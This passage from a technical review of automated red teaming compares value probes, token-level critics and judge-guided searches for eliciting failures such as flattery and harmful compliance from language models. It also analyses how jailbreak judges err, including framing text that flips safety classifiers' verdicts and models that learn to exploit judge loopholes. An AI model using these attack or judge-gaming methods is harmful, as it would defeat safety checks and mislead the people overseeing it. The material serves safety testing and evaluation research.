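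The comparison is therefore between learning value estimates from activations and asking a strong model for them, and the two methods performed about equally. The Max Value Probe was within 0.04 of the judge at every model size, with no statistically clear difference. The Expected Value Probe was 0.05 behind the judge on the smallest model and 0.05 ahead on the largest, where the judge beat random selection by only 0.04 ± 0.07.

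No version of the search used a plain grade of the latest reply, so these results do not show that choosing by forecast works better than choosing by such a grade. The probe may itself work partly as a plain grade. Each training value includes the exchange's own judge score, so a probe that only recognised flattery already present would fit the labels to some extent. Jao and Lampinen report that the probes rank exchanges the judge flags above unflagged ones more than 80% of the time, but this also tests recognition. A probe trained with a discount of 0 instead of 0.9 would learn only the current score, so running the search with it would show how much looking ahead contributes, but they tried only 0.9.

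The choice between average and maximum values made little difference. The Max Value Probe was ahead by 0.04 ± 0.03 on the 4B model, and the two probes were level on the larger models. One explanation the researchers offer is that the average and the maximum tend to rise and fall together when there are only two proposals per conversation. They also suggest that a linear readout may be too simple to capture the difference, or that noise in the judge's scores hides it. The distinction between average and best endings, which was important in the second section, could matter more in a search with many proposals per turn.

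### Learning from a weaker model's failures

A target that behaves well produces few failures to learn from. Jao and Lampinen avoid this problem by reusing audits of the 4B model. They keep the old conversations and judge scores unchanged, run the text through the larger target to collect its activations, and fit a new probe to those activations. They can't reuse the old probe's weights because models of different sizes have activation lists of different lengths.

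Probes made this way matched those trained on the target's own audits. On the 12B and 27B models, the average difference was at most 0.011, with intervals no wider than ±0.034. On Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation, both kinds of probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection, and each beat random selection on 15 of the 18 behaviours. The researchers did not run a Petri audit or a forecasting judge for that model, or train a probe on its own audits, so the result shows that conversations from other models help but not whether the model's own would have helped more.

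These labels reflect how the 4B model's conversations continued. A larger model may comply much less often, and the probe would then overestimate every branch. The beam search only compares branches, so it can still work as long as their order is roughly right. But a tester who used the scores to predict the actual success rate would get a number that is too high.

The close match may also mean that much of the useful information is in the text of the conversation and that any competent model would encode it. If so, a tester could run a closed model's transcript through a small open model and probe the small model's activations. Jao and Lampinen did not test this. Their method needs the target's activations, so only people with the target's weights can use it. All their targets are Gemma models, so it is still unknown whether old audits would transfer between models from different developers.

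### The judge that taught the probe

A probe trained on a judge's labels can learn the judge's mistakes, so it matters whether the same judge labelled the training audits and graded the final ones. Jao and Lampinen describe two judge prompts, one for the forecaster and one for the judge that scores finished audits. The training labels therefore probably came from the second prompt, though they do not name the model that produced the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the final scores in the main comparison.

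If Sonnet also labelled the training audits, the probes had learned to predict the judgments of the same model that graded them, while the Opus forecaster had to predict another model's judgments. That would favour the probes in the comparison. Part of their gain over random selection could also come from finding replies that Sonnet overrates.

The Gemma 4 audits are a partial check because Opus 4.8 graded them. In those audits, the probes beat random selection by 0.11, slightly more than in the main comparison. If Sonnet supplied the labels, the probes kept their advantage under a different judge. But both judges are Anthropic models and may share errors, and the paper reports no human check of the scores.

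Probes can also pick up accidental features of their training data. Before the main study, the researchers built simpler probes from pairs of conversations, one showing a behaviour and one not. A probe built from pairs whose contrasting replies were written by a separate model scored 0.94 on new pairs made the same way, where 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.51 on pairs made in three other ways, apparently because it had learned to recognise that model's style. Mixing all four kinds of training pair raised the average to 0.72.

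Value probes face a similar risk if the name of the behaviour or the auditor's instructions reach the judge. The paper lists several checks, such as judging the transcripts again with those details removed, but does not report their results. A feature that all candidates in a search share, such as the scenario's opening text, does little harm because it cannot change their ranking.

### Asking the target why an attempt failed

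Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, looked for similar information in the target's words instead of its activations. Their targets were agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks. After each failed attempt, a critic explained the failure, and an attacker model used the explanation to write the next attempt. The critic was either the target, in the session where the attempt failed, or a separate session of the same model working from a record of the attempt.

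The overall attack success rate was 63.2% with the target as critic and 57.3% with the separate critic. Success was determined by an automatic check of the simulated environment, not by a language model judging a transcript. The paper does not give the number of tasks, the number of attempts allowed or any error bars, so the six-point difference is hard to interpret. Using the target as critic gave the higher success rate in all six combinations of agent software and attack type, and again in a smaller test with GPT-5.5.

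When the researchers removed the target's reasoning from the session before asking for its criticism, later attempts succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often. The target's advantage as a critic therefore seems to depend on information that an outside reader often does not get. In the Gemma experiments, the probe used the target's activations but did no better than the forecasting judge, which read the whole conversation. The two findings are compatible if access to the target's internal state helps most when the transcript leaves out much of what led to the reply.

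Kang and colleagues ask the target to identify where the attempt failed, which is a form of credit assignment in words. The attacker can use this criticism to decide what to change, but cannot use it to rank eight candidates, as it could with a probe's score. The criticism also relies on the target's cooperation, which a probe does not need. When they asked the target to write the next attempt as well, success fell to 46.2%, and the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

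### Scoring turns and tokens together

A token-level critic would help only modestly when Jao and Lampinen's search chooses between branches. If each reply is 300 tokens long and a perfect critic could identify the four losing candidates after 50 tokens, the search would save 250 tokens on half of its replies, or 42% of the total. In the worked example of the second section, a perfect critic reduced the search's computation by a factor of 69, but there the search could abandon 99 openings out of 100. A token-level critic might be more useful earlier in the turn, while the auditor is still writing its message. The probe cannot help at that point because its input also includes the target's reply.

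When the attacker itself learns from the score, there is a stronger case for scoring each token, but a token-level critic may also be harder to train. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that each step within a message adds one token, while between messages a whole block of text arrives from outside. In red teaming, that block would be the target's reply. The paper argues that a critic that has to predict across both kinds of step drifts towards an average and becomes less accurate. Its method instead estimates one value per turn and gives every token in the message the same credit. The paper reports better results than with a token-level critic on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

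Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine the two. One critic network estimates a value before each message and another before each token, through separate output layers, and the credit for a token is

turn credit + α × (token credit − average token credit in the message)

Suppose the message about the months of work, which earned a credit of 0.24 in the first section, has only three tokens, with token credits of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so with α = 1 the final credits are 0.54, 0.14 and 0.04, which again average 0.24. The turn score determines how much credit the message gets, and the token scores only divide it among the tokens. This avoids the problem with Belaire and colleagues' masking credits, which could have different totals for equally good messages.

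In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, combining turn and token credit worked better than using either alone, both on WebShop and on a set of text-based household tasks. The finished method had the highest overall success rate on all four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues tried. The error bars for the preliminary test reflect repeated runs of the same trained models, not repeated training, so they may understate the uncertainty. The best balance between the two scores is also unclear, since α ranged from 0.25 on one benchmark to 3 on another.

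## What does each kind of score cost to train and run?

A token-level critic needs far more scoring calls than best-of-N, but it can take less compute to run because the target generates one reply instead of many. Training the critic often takes more resources than running it. A tester has to budget for labelled rollouts, scorer calls, tokens the target generates, and access to the target's probabilities or activations.

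### The cost of one reply

Suppose the target writes 200-token replies. A critic that scores the ten likeliest next tokens separately makes 2,000 scoring calls per reply, and one that scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass makes 200. Best-of-16 makes only 16 calls, but the target writes 3,200 tokens. Blockwise selection with four candidates for each 20-token block falls in between, with 40 calls and 800 tokens written.

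The number of calls is a poor measure of compute, because one call may process a single token and another a whole reply. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use a standard approximation that a model with N parameters does about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes. The last two columns of the table apply this to a scorer as large as the target, ignoring the prompt. They show compute relative to an unguided reply, which counts as 1.

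| Method | Scoring calls | Tokens the target writes | Computation, scorer with cache | Computation, scorer without cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 3,200 | 32 | 32 |
| Four candidates per 20-token block | 40 | 800 | 8 | 26 |
| Ten candidate tokens, scored separately | 2,000 | 200 | 11 | about 1,000 |
| Whole vocabulary in one pass | 200 | 200 | 2 | about 100 |

A scorer with a cache stores its computations for the text so far and processes only new tokens. Without a cache, it reprocesses the whole reply for every candidate token, and best-of-16 then takes much less compute than either token-level method. Caching works for scorers that process text from left to right, such as Deng and Raffel's, because adding a token doesn't change what they computed for earlier tokens. A classifier that processes text in both directions has to reprocess the whole text each time.

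The compute needed also depends on the scorer's size relative to the target's. If the scorer is a tenth the size of the target and has a cache, scoring ten candidates per token takes 2 times the compute of generating one response without scoring, and best-of-16 takes 17.6 times. Deng and Raffel calculate that scoring 20 candidates per token with GPT-2 Small multiplies the compute needed to run GPT-2 Large by 3.4, but multiplies it by only 1.03 for LLaMA 65B. They did not time these runs, and they note that the cache takes up GPU memory and slows generation.

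The small scorer also reduced toxicity less in the large model, LLaMA 65B, than in GPT-2 Large. At the same settings, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic fell from 21.5% to 8.1% for LLaMA 65B, and from 25.7% to 0.5% for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect that LLaMA's different way of splitting text into tokens distorted the scores, and they recommend a small scorer from the target's own model family.

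Waiting time depends on how much of the computation can run in parallel, as well as on the total amount. Best-of-16 can generate all its replies in parallel, so on hardware with spare capacity it may take little longer than generating a single reply. A token-level critic and the target have to run one after the other, 200 times.

### Scoring every next token at once

FaRMA, the model by Rashid and colleagues that values a prefix by its best completion, uses the architecture of a language model to avoid a separate call for each candidate token. A language model takes a prefix and outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary, which determines how likely that token is to come next. FaRMA instead outputs the value of the prefix with each token added, so one pass scores any number of candidates.

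Training alternates between two losses. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of finished responses. The second uses partial responses cut from the preferred ones, and minimises

½ × (V(prefix) − max over next tokens u of V(prefix + u))²

The first loss trains the model to score finished responses, and the second carries those scores back to earlier tokens, one token at a time. An ordinary reward model would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary to find the maximum score. Scoring all the tokens in one pass makes this training practical and also speeds up generation.

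Taking the maximum of so many estimates tends to select one that is too high. If 50,000 equally good next tokens have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate is about 0.42 above the true value, and training passes this error back to the shorter prefix. The proof that FaRMA ranks the best prefix first assumes unlimited data, which would remove such errors.

*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) shows that one-pass scoring also limits what a critic can represent. The scorer it studies condenses the prefix into a list of d numbers and combines it with a fixed list for each possible next token. If the scores are arranged in a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token, each row must be a mixture of the same d or fewer basic patterns. The paper's counterexample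 is a rule that allows only certain pairs of first and last names. With enough names, the rule needs more than d patterns, so no one-pass scorer of that size can fit it. A search for leaked personal data might run into this limit, since the correct next digit of a phone number depends on whose number it is.

Toxicity and sentiment seem to be simpler. Troshin and colleagues found that a scorer that makes a separate call for each candidate could have learned more complicated patterns but did not on either task. A one-pass model trained to imitate it steered generation about as well.

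### Measured times

Rashid and colleagues timed FaRMA against other methods on 100 summaries and 50 dialogue replies. ARGS, PARGS and Controlled Decoding each scored ten candidates per token. CARDS scores longer segments and has the language model rewrite any that fall below a threshold. The standard errors of the rewards are between 0.12 and 0.22.

| Method | Summaries, reward | Summaries, minutes | Dialogue, reward | Dialogue, minutes |
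|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| FaRMA, half-size scorer | not tested | not tested | 1.41 | 3 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| CARDS, higher threshold | 2.16 | 45 | 2.81 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
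| Fine-tuning with PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

On summaries, FaRMA took 2.5 times as long as plain sampling and ARGS took 16 times as long. The calculation above gives ratios of 2 and 11 for scorers with a cache, so it ranks the methods correctly but understates the overhead. The measured ratios are rough because the times are in whole minutes.

FaRMA was the best of the guided methods when time was short. With more time, CARDS reached higher rewards, but its ten replies to the same dialogue prompt were nearly identical (an overlap score of 0.86, compared with 0.24 for FaRMA), which would be a serious problem in red teaming.

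Rashid and colleagues left best-of-N out of the comparison because CARDS had already beaten it on both reward and efficiency. A tester would still want to see it, because best-of-10 beat prefix scoring on two of three tasks in the group's 2024 experiments. At the speed of plain sampling, generating ten replies per prompt would take about 20 minutes in sequence and far less in parallel.

*FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) reports a more recent timing for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its method computes the reward model's guidance once and reuses it for several tokens. It ran up to 4.4 times faster than sequential guided decoding, with similar quality.

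### How often to score

Scoring less often also saves computation in ordinary language models. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) makes the interval between scoring calls adjustable, with beam search at one end and best-of-N at the other. In its method, the model writes one step for each candidate, the scorer discards the weak candidates, and the model writes the rest of the block only for those that remain. With 16 candidates, four of them kept, and blocks of five steps, the model writes 16 + 4 × 4 = 32 steps instead of 16 × 5 = 80.

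The best interval between scores depends on how good the scorer is. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats the choice of interval as an optimisation problem that depends on the compute budget, the difficulty of the task and the scorer's accuracy at each step. Both papers are about finding correct solutions, but the same choice arises in a red-teaming search. The results of Controlled Decoding suggest that a weak critic should score less often.

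Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, bound how far such choices can move the output from the base model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. The researchers disprove that with a model that has only two replies, equally likely. Its divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. For blockwise selection they prove that

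KL divergence ≤ expected number of blocks × (ln n − (n − 1)/n)

because the divergence of a whole reply is the sum of what each choice adds. Ten choices among four candidates give a bound of 6.4. Best-of-n has the same bound only when n is about 1,570, which would take 314,000 tokens instead of 800. The practical advantage is smaller than this suggests. Beirami and colleagues put it at similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an n about ten times smaller.

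The bound can show that a search is too weak to produce a failure every time. In the worked example from the second section, one reply in 1,000 fails, so a search that always produced the failure would have a divergence of at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Ten choices among four candidates cannot reach that divergence, whichever critic is used.

The bound holds for any scorer, including a useless one, so a high bound does not mean that a search will succeed. It also does not depend on where in the reply the important choice falls. In the worked example, only one opening in 100 can lead to the failure, so four candidates for the first block include a good one 4% of the time, and later choices cannot make up for a bad opening. The tester should use most of the token budget at the start. A hundred candidates for the first ten tokens use 1,000 tokens and include a good opening 63% of the time.

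### Access to the target

Best-of-N with an outside judge needs only the text the target produces, and so does ranking whole conversation turns with a judge that predicts where they will lead. Blockwise selection also needs the target to continue a reply from a given point, which a chat service may not allow.

Steering individual tokens requires the probabilities of at least the most likely next tokens. Troshin and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that a tester can get these probabilities for a small number of candidate tokens, even from a model available only through an interface. Jao and Lampinen's Value Probes need the target's activations, so the tester must have access to its weights.

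### When training pays for itself

Whole-response reward models and some token-level critics can be trained on existing labels. FaRMA uses ordinary preference pairs. Deng and Raffel trained their toxicity scorer on two million human-rated comments, giving each prefix the rating of the full comment. This training requires no rollouts, but neither critic learns how often a particular target fails from a given prefix. Deng and Raffel also weight each prefix by its length, so in a 200-token text the first ten prefixes together get 0.3% of the weight, although stopping a search there would save the most computation.

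The one-off cost of training pays for itself after

training cost / (cost per search without the critic − cost per search with it)

searches. The timings that Rashid and colleagues report give one example. Training FaRMA for summaries took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 280 GPU-minutes. It then wrote a summary in 3.0 seconds, compared with 19.4 for methods that score candidates separately. If a single A40 did the writing, a tester who already had an ordinary reward model would recover the training cost after about 1,000 summaries.

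Fine-tuning may take even less compute. The paper describes DPO as needing more compute to train, but its DPO run took 150 minutes on one A40, about half of FaRMA's GPU time. The run trained only a small set of added weights, and the resulting model earned a similar reward and generated text faster. Fine-tuning makes sense for an attacker model but less so for the target, because a fine-tuned target is no longer the model the tester set out to examine.

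When failures are rare, the rollouts needed to train a critic make a net saving much harder to reach. Suppose the critic in the worked example needs 100 failures in its training data before it can identify a good opening. Finding them by blind sampling takes 100,000 replies, or 20 million tokens. A perfect critic then saves about 197,000 tokens on each further failure, so after about 102 more failures it has saved as many tokens as its training data took. The break-even point is almost the same in judge calls, since the critic cuts those from 1,000 per failure to about ten.

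A tester studying a single prompt would therefore already have 100 failures before the critic became useful, and might not want 100 more. Training the critic makes more sense if it also works on other prompts, or if the tester needs many failures for safety training. Contrastive twist learning can reduce the initial work by using the half-trained critic to find more examples. But the critic's values are still specific to one target and one way of continuing, so changing either may require new rollouts.

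Value Probes make up for their training calls more easily because their labels can come from grading that auditors already do. In the experiments by Jao and Lampinen, a judge graded all 96 exchanges of every audit. The forecasting judge added 288 calls, so replacing it with a probe cut the total from 384 to 96 per audit. If a tester had to grade old audits from scratch, at one call per exchange, 30 audits of 96 exchanges would take 2,880 calls, and the probe would save that many over the next ten audits. A developer that keeps its graded transcripts doesn't need those extra calls, even when it moves to a new target.

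## What happens when the judge behind the score is wrong?

Token-level critics and whole-response scores usually get their labels from the same judge. A token-level critic predicts the judge's verdict earlier, but it does not correct a wrong verdict. Several studies from 2026 compared judges with human raters and found errors large enough to change which attack looks strongest and which target looks safest.

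### Two calculations

Suppose a target fails in 0.1% of its replies. The judge catches 90% of the failures (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies (its false-positive rate). Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are failures and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless replies. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. This share is the judge's precision. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula for how often a judge flags a reply:

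flag rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

In the example the flag rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true failure rate.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because a test case usually counts as a success if the judge flags at least one reply. If no attack ever works and the judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one flag in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The tester would report an attack success rate of 63% for a target that never failed. The first section gave the same rate for a target that really fails 1% of the time, so the tester can't distinguish the two targets by their reported rates.

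For the target that fails 0.1% of the time, 100 tries produce a real failure in 9.5% of cases and a flag in 67%.

### What a critic learns from false flags

A critic trained on rollouts estimates how often the judge will flag the finished reply, which is not quite the same as how often the target will fail. How much this matters depends on which replies the judge wrongly flags.

In the second section's worked example, one opening in 100 leads to a failure 10% of the time and the others never do. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies whatever their opening, a perfect critic gives the failure-prone opening a value of 0.099 and every other opening 0.01, so the ranking is still right. The critic also raises precision, because 91% of flags on replies from the failure-prone opening are correct, compared with 8% of flags on replies in general.

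Now suppose all the false flags come from one style of writing. One opening in 20 makes the target reply in a dramatic tone, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of these dramatic replies as failures but makes no other false flags. The overall false-positive rate is still 1% and precision is still 8%. But the critic now gives the dramatic openings a value of 0.2 and the good opening 0.09. A search through 100 openings will almost certainly include a dramatic one, keep it, and end up with only false flags. This happens more reliably as the critic gets better at predicting the judge.

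Adding up scores over a conversation also adds up the judge's errors. Jao and Lampinen note that both kinds of Value Probe inherit the judge's noise from later exchanges. At their discount of 0.9, if a judge overrates a certain tone by 0.05 in every exchange, the value of the first of 12 exchanges is 0.36 too high. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 per exchange would add up to a standard deviation of only about 0.22. Training on many conversations averages out most of this random error, but not a consistent preference for a tone.

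### People check what the judges flagged

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks included sampling replies to the plain request and best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts. One of the five attacks used a judge's score in its search, through the REINFORCE objective of Geisler and colleagues.

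People rated 6,642 of the replies that StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the target had complied, not whether its answer would work in practice. The paper's counts and percentages for replies rated harmful and not harmful contradict each other, so StrongREJECT was right about either 22% or 78% of these replies. The 22% figure fits better with the paper's remark that high ratings were rarer than low ones.

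Four other judges then classified a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also varied by target. On replies to the plain requests, HarmBench's classifier, one of the four, was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Changing the score at which a reply is flagged would not have helped much. With JailJudge, another of the four, a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, depending on the attack.

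This test was unusually hard because one judge had already flagged every reply in it, so it contained few of the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. It is close to the situation of a tester who has finished a search and wants to know which replies were flagged correctly, but it does not measure how accurate these judges are on ordinary output.

Schwinn and colleagues correct each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack. In the case they illustrate, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N draws a huge number of replies, so it gives the judge the most chances to make a mistake.

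The correction is exact for a search that stops at its first flag. In the calculation above, it reduces 67% to 5.5%, the share of cases in which the first flagged reply is a real failure. A search that makes all 100 attempts finds a real failure in 9.5% of cases, so the corrected figure is too low for that search. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request. With a precision of 8%, it takes about 35 independent flags to have a 95% chance that at least one is real, and with a precision of 80% it takes two. If the target never fails on a request, all the flags are false and collecting more doesn't help.

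The study also found that flagged replies did not become more harmful as the attacks continued optimising. This is weaker evidence that the attacks were only fooling judges, because the raters saw only flagged replies. An attack that turned many refusals into harmful replies, without making the harmful ones worse, would produce the same result.

### Dedicated classifiers and prompted judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares one dedicated classifier with three prompted language models on 596 completions from HarmBench's validation set, each labeled by three people. A majority of the three labeled 45% of the completions harmful. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

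| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81% | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 94% | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 89% | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The four judges would give success rates between 3% and 53% for the same replies. Multiplying the classifier's 53% by its precision gives 44%, very close to the true rate. The same correction barely changes the 8% from Qwen2.5 7B, because nearly all of that judge's errors are missed failures.

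Precision also falls as real failures get rarer, as it did for the critic's flags in the second section. If the classifier kept its false-positive rate of 16% in a search where one reply in 1,000 fails, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. That rate would probably be far lower, since most of the harmless replies would be plain refusals, but a tester still can't assume the precision measured on a validation set where nearly half the replies are harmful.

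Gao also tested whether harmless framing text could change a verdict when the harmful content stayed the same. Among replies that a prompted judge had correctly flagged, at least one kind of framing changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the classifier. However, an attack that used the classifier's weights changed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the changed verdicts and found that all 80 replies were still harmful. A search could therefore discard real failures because of how the target phrases them.

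These prompted judges were small models that gave one-word verdicts, and Gao did not tune their instructions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran five published judging procedures on a stronger model with 27 billion parameters and compared them with the HarmBench classifier. Mu tested them on 400 human-labelled pairs of prompts and replies from JailbreakQR and 330 from JailMeter-Eva, which leaves out refusals.

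JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, was the best of the six. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, in a version that first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. The HarmBench classifier came third. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, matched people's verdicts on 85.5% of the second set, not much better than the 78% it would get by calling every reply a failed attack.

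JailbreakBench's errors on the second set were also the reverse of those in Gao's study. With a precision of 64.7%, about 30 of its 85 flags were wrong, and it missed about 18 of the 73 real successes. Because the two kinds of error partly cancelled, it would have reported a success rate of 26% when the truth was 22%. A reported rate can therefore be nearly correct even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Prompted judges as a group don't lean towards either misses or false alarms, and their errors depend on both the instructions and the underlying model.

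The same researchers built JADES and JailbreakQR, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success. JADES also did best on the other set, which makes this less worrying. But even its false-positive rate of 3.9% is high for a search. If all 100 tries produced harmless replies of the kind in JailMeter-Eva, the chance of at least one false flag would be 98%. If 90 of them were refusals that the judge always recognised, the chance would still be about a third.

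### False flags on the hardest prompts

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured judge errors in a best-of-N experiment. The search made 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests and drew one reply to each version from Qwen2.5 3B, for a total of four million replies. Granite Guardian, a two-billion-parameter safety model, and the HarmBench classifier scored the replies. The precision figures in the table come from a blind human check of 500 replies. "Known harmful replies" are those that at least one of the judges flagged. The flag rates come from a related run on the same requests.

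| What counts as a success | Replies flagged | Precision | Known harmful replies caught | Requests with no success in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flag from Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% | 85% | 0 of 400 |
| A flag from the HarmBench classifier | 0.3% | 79% | 30% | 5 of 400 |
| Flags from both | 0.1% | 88% | 15% | 39 of 400 |

By Granite Guardian's scoring, best-of-N eventually got a harmful reply to every request. But on the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 checked replies that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all replies to these requests, and at that rate the chance of at least one false success in 100 tries is 76%. This experiment is a real example of the second calculation above.

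This again happens because real failures are rare. They almost disappear on the hardest requests, while the false flags continue. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where the share of false positives rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. Sampling more solutions did not close the gap between automatic and manual grading. A red-teaming search uses most of its budget on hard requests, and its most impressive reported results come from them, so flags on those requests most need checking.

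Biroli also fitted a law to runs with up to 100 altered versions per request and used it to predict how many requests would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. In this law, each request has its own average chance of success per attempt, and the logarithm of this chance roughly follows a bell curve across requests. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is approximately the average of e^(−N × chance).

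The form of the law still fit under a stricter judge. The predicted share of unbroken requests was off by 4% to 23% on average, whether a success meant a flag from Granite Guardian, from the HarmBench classifier or from both. But the fitted constants depended heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5 3B, the typical request's chance of success per attempt was one in 22 with Granite Guardian, one in 690 with HarmBench, and one in 1,900 when both had to agree.

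Changing the judge also changed which model looked safer. The chance for Qwen2.5 7B was one in 81 with Granite Guardian as the judge, which made the larger model seem harder to break, but one in 430 with HarmBench, which made the larger model seem easier to break. Biroli tuned the strength of the alterations separately for each model, so comparisons between models are rough, but both judges scored the same replies. The law evidently predicts what a given judge will count as success, and it can do this accurately even if most of the judge's flags are wrong.

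Adding a constant false-positive rate to the fit did not solve the problem. The best value for the smaller model was 0.3%, and including it hardly changed the constants. A constant rate is a poor description because, in the human check, the hardest requests had a false-positive rate almost five times as high.

### Human audits

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can run Fiedler's formula backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from a sample with human labels and then calculates

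true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the first calculation, this gives (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the correct answer. But if the audit had measured a false-positive rate of 1.1%, the answer would have been negative. Measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 labelled harmless replies.

Labeling only flagged replies takes less work. With 300 labels, a tester could measure the precision of 8% with a standard error of 1.6 points. But this leaves out the failures that the judge missed, and there may be many. In Biroli's audit, 3 of 96 replies that both judges had passed were harmful. If that rate holds for all 3.8 million such replies, about 119,000 of them are harmful, four times as many as the two judges caught together. Three examples are weak evidence, but even the bottom of the confidence interval, 1%, would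 mean 38,000 harmful replies.

An audit of a judge on one system may not apply to another. Fiedler studied judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. When the correction for judge errors used the same error rates for both models, one comparison confidently favoured the worse model. In simulations with a weak judge, a shared correction could be less accurate than no correction. A tester comparing attacks or targets therefore needs a separate audit for each.

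The audited replies should also differ from those used to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects, but on the full set of 54 it matched them 51.9% of the time.

### A second judge

Requiring two judges to agree removes the false flags they do not share. In Biroli's experiment, this raised precision from 14% for Granite Guardian alone to 88%. However, it also missed most of the real failures, since only 15% of the known harmful replies were flagged by both judges.

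Agreement between judges helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. A judge's accuracy was as low as 17% on replies that the other three all misjudged. Averaging the four scores did not clearly bring them into line with the human ratings either.

The same researchers tried restricting the test to the 41 requests that the judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. They chose those requests using the judges' accuracy on the labelled replies, so part of the gain may be luck. The restricted test also leaves out the kinds of harm that judges often fail to recognise.

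### Outcomes a program can check

A program can detect some failures without a judge, such as whether an agent deleted a file or sent a message in the simulated environments that Kang and colleagues used. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows how a checkable outcome exposes a judge's errors. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward, but they also had the correct answers. Every ten training steps, they counted the wrong answers that the judge had accepted. They considered only rises of at least five percentage points above the starting level, to separate the judge's original errors from those the models had learned to exploit during training.

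An automatic check can be wrong too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of tests. If the tests cover too little, some wrong programs pass, and generating more programs does not lower the chance that a passing one is wrong. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling, however many programs the model writes. When accepting a wrong program was penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. No such check exists for flattery or for most of the other behaviours in Jao and Lampinen's audits.

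### A different judge at the end

The last remedy is to grade the final results with a different judge from the one that guided the search. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its evaluation judge, a 235-billion-parameter model, only after training, so that training cannot adapt to it. In red teaming, a separate judge would expose inflated results such as Ferret's 100% success rates, which came from the same judge that had guided the search.

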